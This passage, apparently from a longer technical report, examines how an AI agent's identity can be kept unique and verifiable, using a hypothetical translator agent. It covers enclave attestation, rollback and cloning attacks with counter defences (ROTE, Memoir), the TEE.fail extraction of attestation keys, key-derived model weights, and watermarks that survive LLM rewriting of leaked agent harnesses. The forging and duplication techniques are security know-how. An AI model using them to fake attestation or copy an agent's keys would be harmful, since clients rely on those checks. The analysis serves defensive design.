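It would also need to know whether the record is still current. Someone who copies the translator and its complete migration record can present both, and He and Yu acknowledge that an offline check can't detect this. The publisher could ask Harbour for the latest authority number and have the translator sign a new random number with its current key. That would expose an instance with a retired key, but not one with a copy of the current key.

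The record would also help the publisher interpret old reviews. *SoulAuth* (KunYuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that past events should stay attached to a lasting identity when its credentials or runtime change. The paper's software does this only partly so far. If the translator's reviews stayed with its identity and the record dated each change of model, the publisher could see that, say, 380 of the 400 reviews came from before the latest change. The publisher might then order a short sample before sending the translator a whole book.

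## Tying a key to hardware or to model weights

A signed migration record can't expose a copy of an agent that holds the current key, so some designers have tried to make agents impossible to copy. They either lock the private key inside a chip or tie it to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.

### A key that stays in the chip

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, cannot read. Intel calls such an area an enclave in its Software Guard Extensions (SGX). Suppose Harbour runs the message-signing part of its translator in an enclave. That part generates its key pair there and releases only the public key and signatures.

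A buyer can't tell from a signature where the key is. Attestation supplies that evidence:

1. The buyer sends a new random number.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program in the enclave.
3. It signs a statement containing this hash, the random number and the translator's public key, using an attestation key that the chip maker has certified.
4. The buyer checks the signature and the chip maker's certificate, then compares the hash with that of a program it considers safe.

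The buyer then knows which program holds the key, but not which language model it uses if the model runs outside the enclave. Newer server processors protect whole virtual machines, and Nvidia offers similar protection for its graphics processors, so an owner can run the model in a protected environment too.

### How an owner can still reset or duplicate the agent

An enclave's memory disappears when the computer restarts, so the program has to save its state to a file on an ordinary disk. It encrypts the file so that only the same program on the same processor can open it. The computer's owner can't read or alter the file, but can replace it with an older copy.

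*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a payment program in an enclave. The account starts with 300. The owner sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, leaving nothing. He then restarts the program with the first saved file, which resets the balance to 300. When he sends 100 to a third person, he has spent 400 from an account that never held more than 300. The program can't detect this because the old file is genuine and the processor keeps no record from one run to the next.

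The owner can also start two enclaves from one saved file. If the translator's file contains its private key, both instances can sign with it. Both also pass attestation, because each is the approved program on a genuine chip. The instances must run on the same computer, but otherwise the client faces the same problem as with any shared key, even though the key never left the chip.

### One reset attempt against a counter

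The usual remedy is to keep a counter in protected hardware that only lets it increase. Whenever the program saves its state, it increments the counter and writes the new number into the file. When it restarts, it accepts only a file whose number matches the counter.

| Day | Event | Counter | Number in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Harbour keeps a copy of the saved file | 41 | 41 |
| Tuesday | The translator accepts an exclusive contract | 42 | 42 |
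| Wednesday | It replaces its key | 43 | 43 |
| Thursday | Harbour puts Monday's file back | 43 | 41 |

On Thursday the program compares 41 with 43 and stops. Harbour can't lower the counter, and it can't change the number in the file without invalidating the file.

Two instances started from Wednesday's file would both pass this check. To stop the second one, the program also has to check the counter before every save. If the first instance records a contract as number 44, the second will find at its next save that the counter is no longer at 43. Until then, the second instance can still sign messages, so the program should save each binding promise before signing it.

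The counter also blocks legitimate repairs. If Thursday's fault destroyed the latest file, Harbour has only Monday's copy, and the translator can't restart. To prevent this, Harbour would need to store every new file in several places.

### Memoir: recovering from a crash

Raising the counter and saving the file are separate steps. If the power fails after the counter reaches 44 but before the new file is on disk, the newest file still has number 43. The program will then reject every file it receives. Parno, Lorch and colleagues (2011), in *Memoir*, solve this by storing a summary of the program's history in the chip instead of a number. After each request *r*, the program updates the summary *h*:

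*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

The computer writes each request to disk before submitting it. After a crash, it gives the program the last saved file, which contains *h*₄₃, and the interrupted request *r*₄₄. The program computes H(*h*₄₃ ‖ *r*₄₄) and compares the result with the summary in the chip. If they match, it repeats the request. An owner who staged the crash to submit a different request would produce a different hash.

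Repeating a request is safe only if the program does exactly the same thing again. Memoir therefore requires deterministic programs, which take any random numbers from a saved seed. Language models often aren't deterministic, so the translator would probably need two parts. The model would decide whether to accept a contract, and a small protected program would receive that decision as a request, record it and sign it.

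Parno and colleagues built Memoir on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. The chip's permanent memory is expected to survive only about 100,000 writes, so one write a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. A second version of Memoir writes to this memory only twice each time the computer starts. They estimate the chip would then last more than 136 years, but the computer needs a backup battery to save the summary when the power fails. Memoir added 76 milliseconds to each request, and the second version reduced this by 17 milliseconds.

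A computer-checked proof with 5,816 steps shows that Memoir keeps a program's state continuous. The proof assumes the attacker can't read the hardware directly.

Memoir identifies a program by the hash of its code, so every new version counts as a different program. To let an owner upgrade without losing the agent's state, the old program checks the developer's signature on the new version's hash, encrypts its state for the new program and permanently stops accepting requests. An operator could remove Enoch's fence from an old installation, but in Memoir the protected program itself prevents the old version from continuing.

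Moving a program to another computer is harder because the counter stays in the old chip. In *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), the counter on the new machine starts at zero, and the software adds the old machine's final value to it. If that value doesn't arrive correctly, the program stops.

### ROTE: machines that remember for one another

Matetic and colleagues found that incrementing one of SGX's own counters took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and that the memory that stored them wore out after about 1.05 million writes. A program that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in about three days. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery from the computer also deleted all the counters.

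They designed ROTE so that a group of computers with SGX could store one another's counters. If the translator's computer belonged to such a group, an update would work like this:

1. The translator's enclave asks a helper enclave on the same computer to raise its counter.
2. The helper signs the new value and sends it to the other computers.
3. Each of them stores the value and sends it back.
4. The helper returns these replies for a final confirmation.
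5. Once enough computers have confirmed, the translator saves its new state.

After a restart, the helper asks the group for the latest value it signed. If Harbour restores Monday's file, which has the number 41, the other computers return 43 and the translator stops.

Suppose *f* computers in the group are dishonest and *u* may fail to answer. ROTE then needs a group of

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

Since *u* computers may not answer, the helper can only count on *n* − *u* = *f* + *u* + 1 answers when it stores or retrieves a value. Any two sets of that size share at least *f* + 1 computers, so at least one honest computer took part both times. To tolerate one dishonest computer and one silent one, the group needs four computers and the helper needs three answers. The dishonest computer can repeat an old value but can't invent a higher one, because it can't forge the helper's signature.

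A dishonest computer may also refuse to answer. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a research blog on distributed systems, points out that *u* must therefore be at least *f* for the group to keep working. The minimum size is then 3*f* + 1, so a group needs seven computers to tolerate two dishonest ones.

An attacker can still defeat ROTE by resetting every computer in the group to its initial state. Harbour could do this if it owned the whole group, so a cautious client would want several owners in different places. Distance makes updates slower. ROTE added 1 to 2 milliseconds to an update on a local network, but updates between distant sites took hundreds of milliseconds. That delay would matter little for a translator that records a few contracts a day.

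Running such a group is the greater burden. *CRISP* (2024), which proposes another way to protect stored data, describes ROTE's complexity as an obstacle to wide adoption. According to *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), ROTE also lacks a procedure for changing the group's membership, which the later system Nimble added. An agent meant to last ten years would need such a procedure, since some of the group's computers would fail in that time.

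Decentralized Thoughts describes a different approach, in which an enclave generates a new key at every restart and never saves the old one. After a reset, the group has to admit the agent again as a new member. This makes every reset visible, but clients lose the stable key they use to recognise the agent. The group also has to agree on a current list of admitted keys. If too many members restart at once, the system stops or depends on an outside authority to rebuild the list.

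### When the attacker owns the machine

All these protections assume that the chip keeps its secrets from whoever owns the computer. That assumption failed for current servers in October 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting attestation keys from Intel machines that counted as fully trusted and up to date. The attack required physical access and less than $1,000 of mostly second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a similar set-up at about $170,000. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor.

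With an extracted attestation key, they could sign a statement that a program was running under protection when it wasn't. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. If Harbour did this, it could run the translator without protection, copy its private key and still show buyers a valid attestation. Counters would not help, because Harbour could remove the program's check and attest to the original version.

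Hardware therefore protects Harbour from a thief who breaks in over the internet better than it protects clients from Harbour. A client who wants proof that only one translator exists needs protection from Harbour itself, which has the easiest access to the machine.

The chip makers never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces that the company plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair existing processors with a software update. Both companies expect data centre operators to guard their machines. But some blockchain networks admit any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it is, because they don't want to trust operators.

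Intel could at least revoke keys. The researchers had set up an automated service that made fake attestations with a genuine extracted key, and Intel updated its revocation lists in response. A checking tool supplied with the service kept accepting the fakes because it used an old saved list, much as browsers accepted revoked certificates after Heartbleed.

The chip maker is thus a trust anchor for attestation. It certifies the attestation keys and announces which ones are no longer valid, much like a certificate authority (CA). Harbour can change CAs in minutes, but it has to replace its servers to change chip makers.

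Since the attack, some networks now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. Both measures make it harder for an owner to tamper with a chip unobserved, but they also bring in another party, because a cloud company has to vouch for the location or someone has to maintain the list.

### Computing the weights from the key

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, tries to remove the chip maker by using mathematics to tie the key to the model. He calls the result "cryptographic individuality". A model normally gets its weights from training, but Suzuki computes them from the agent's private key:

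*W* = HKDF(*sk*, *tag*)

Here *W* is the full set of weights, *sk* is the private key and *tag* is a fixed label. HKDF is a standard function that expands a secret into as many random-looking bytes as needed, and the same key always gives the same weights.

To register, the agent publishes its public key and a hash of its weights on the Solana blockchain. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that both come from the same private key, which reveals neither the key nor the weights. The agent then publishes a hash of its state after every step. A program on the blockchain accepts the step only if it passes these checks:

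- The previous state is the latest one on record.
- A proof shows that a model computed the new state from the previous one, using weights that match the registered hash.
- The agent's private key has signed the new state.

If the cryptography is sound and the software is correct, the signature alone prevents anyone without the private key from adding a step. The check on the weights keeps the owner, who has the key, from swapping in a different model under the same identity.

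Stealing only the weights lets a thief run the model, but not sign its steps or derive the private key. A thief who has the private key, however, can recompute the weights and take over the agent completely. The agent's identity therefore still depends on a short secret that anyone with access can copy. Suzuki's agent kept this key unencrypted on a single computer.

Two processes with the same key can't both add a step at the same position in a history. When Suzuki submitted two such steps at once, the blockchain accepted one and rejected the other. As with KERI, either process could still add the next step unnoticed. A key holder could also register the same key with another program or blockchain and start a separate history there.

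If an agent's key is stolen, its owner has to abandon the identity, because the design has no way to move the agent to a new key. Suzuki suggests that a future version could commit to a separate recovery key at registration, which resembles KERI's hidden next key.

### What Suzuki built and what it cost

The test agent was a small, untrained neural network with 416 weights. It ran on a Solana test network for 2.36 days and completed 166 steps, about one every 20 minutes. The software restarted twice, and the blockchain rejected none of the agent's steps. In separate tests, it rejected substituted weights, wrong signatures and old proofs. Suzuki wrote all these attacks himself, so they show that the checks work as designed, but not how well the checks would withstand an inventive attacker.

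Each step needed a proof that took about 39 seconds to generate on a powerful graphics card. Checking the proof used about 247,000 Solana compute units, or 18% of the limit for one transaction. Suzuki expects checking to take the same amount of computation for larger models, but proving time to grow roughly in line with the model's computation. A model with a billion weights has about 2.4 million times as many as his. He notes that publishing the weights and letting others repeat the calculation would take fewer resources for a network as small as the test agent's.

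Training is a more basic obstacle because it changes the weights. They would no longer match the key, and the blockchain would reject the next step. Suzuki added a way to replace the weights with a new set computed from the same key, but these are as random as the old ones, so no useful language model could get its weights this way. He hopes that a later design will prove each training step instead.

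For agents based on language models, he proposes signing a continuous record of the agent's prompts and memories while allowing the underlying model to change. This record would be much like the histories KERI keeps, and it would leave the same question of who holds the key.

### Identifiers that include a hash of the model

A simpler method works with any trained model. The owner hashes the weights file and includes the hash in the agent's identifier. Otsuka and colleagues describe this hash as stable until someone retrains the model, and note that two deployments of the same weights share an identity at this level even if they behave differently.

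| What the identifier is made from | After a model update | Two running copies |
|---|---|---|
| A public key | Stays the same | Same identifier if they share the key |
| A hash of the weights | Changes | Same identifier, even with different owners |
| A hash of the weights and instructions | Changes if either changes | Same identifier |
| A public key and a hash of the weights | Changes | Same identifier if they share the key |

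If Harbour updated its model every three months, the translator would have 40 identifiers after ten years, and its reviews would be split among them. Even converting the weights to a more compact format changes the hash, although the agent may behave almost as before. Many owners also rent a model over the internet and never see its weights, so they would have to rely on the provider for the hash.

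Harbour could instead keep the identifier and put the hash in a dated credential. Clients would see that the model had changed, and the reviews would stay under the same identifier. A credential proves only that its issuer named this model, so a client who wanted evidence that the model was running would again need attestation.

### Marks in copied agent software

A hash also can't be used to recognise software that someone has copied and altered, because changing one character changes the hash. In *What Survives Self-Evolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied hidden marks that might survive such changes to an agent's harness, the set of instructions and tools around its model. One harness, Anthropic's Claude Code, leaked when a packaging mistake exposed its 512,000 lines, and copies appeared elsewhere within hours.

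In one scenario, a plagiarist takes a leaked harness and sells it as original work after running it through a program that uses a language model to rewrite it repeatedly, keeping the versions that score better. Existing marks did badly against one such program, GEPA. A watermark in the text of the instructions survived in none of 12 copies, and a mark called AgentMark survived in five.

Li and colleagues hid their own mark in the agent's behavior. Their test agent looks for objects in a simulated home, using a table of likely places. Some places are about equally likely, such as a side table, the fridge or a dining table for an apple. A secret key sets the order of these places, and the owner commits to the key before releasing the software. To test a suspected copy, someone watches where it searches in at least 40 games and checks whether the order fits the owner's key better than 199 other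 keys. Deleting the table makes the agent worse at its task, so there is some reason to keep it when using a program to rewrite the software.

| Rewriting program | Language model that rewrote the harness | Copies in which the mark was detected |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Qwen3.6 | 34 of 35 |
| GEPA | Llama 3.3 | 7 of 7 |
| GEPA | gpt-6-luna | 6 of 8 |
| GEPA | gpt-oss | 0 of 6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3.6 | 15 of 20 |
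| All | | 62 of 76 |

The table covers only copies in which the program had rewritten the file containing the mark. The failures with gpt-oss happened because the model tended to replace most of the table with a remark that the rest was unchanged, and GEPA saved the shortened file.

The test gave only one false positive in 1,400 runs on software that had never contained the mark, and five in 1,243 runs with other owners' keys. But the mark is easy to remove on purpose. A plagiarist who knows the method can shuffle the near-ties without measurably harming the agent. Even one who doesn't know it can ask for more general code, which removed the key in 75% to 100% of rewrites.

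Harbour could try something similar with the translator, for example by fixing the order in which it consults equally good dictionaries. If a rival's agent followed the same secret order, Harbour would have evidence that the two agents had a common origin, which could help in a dispute over stolen software.

It would not help a client decide which translator to pay. The authorised successor, a restored backup, a second copy and a thief's version would all consult the dictionaries in the same order, and so might a specialist that Harbour had spawned. The authorised successor could even be the one that didn't follow that order, if Harbour had rewritten its harness since the theft.
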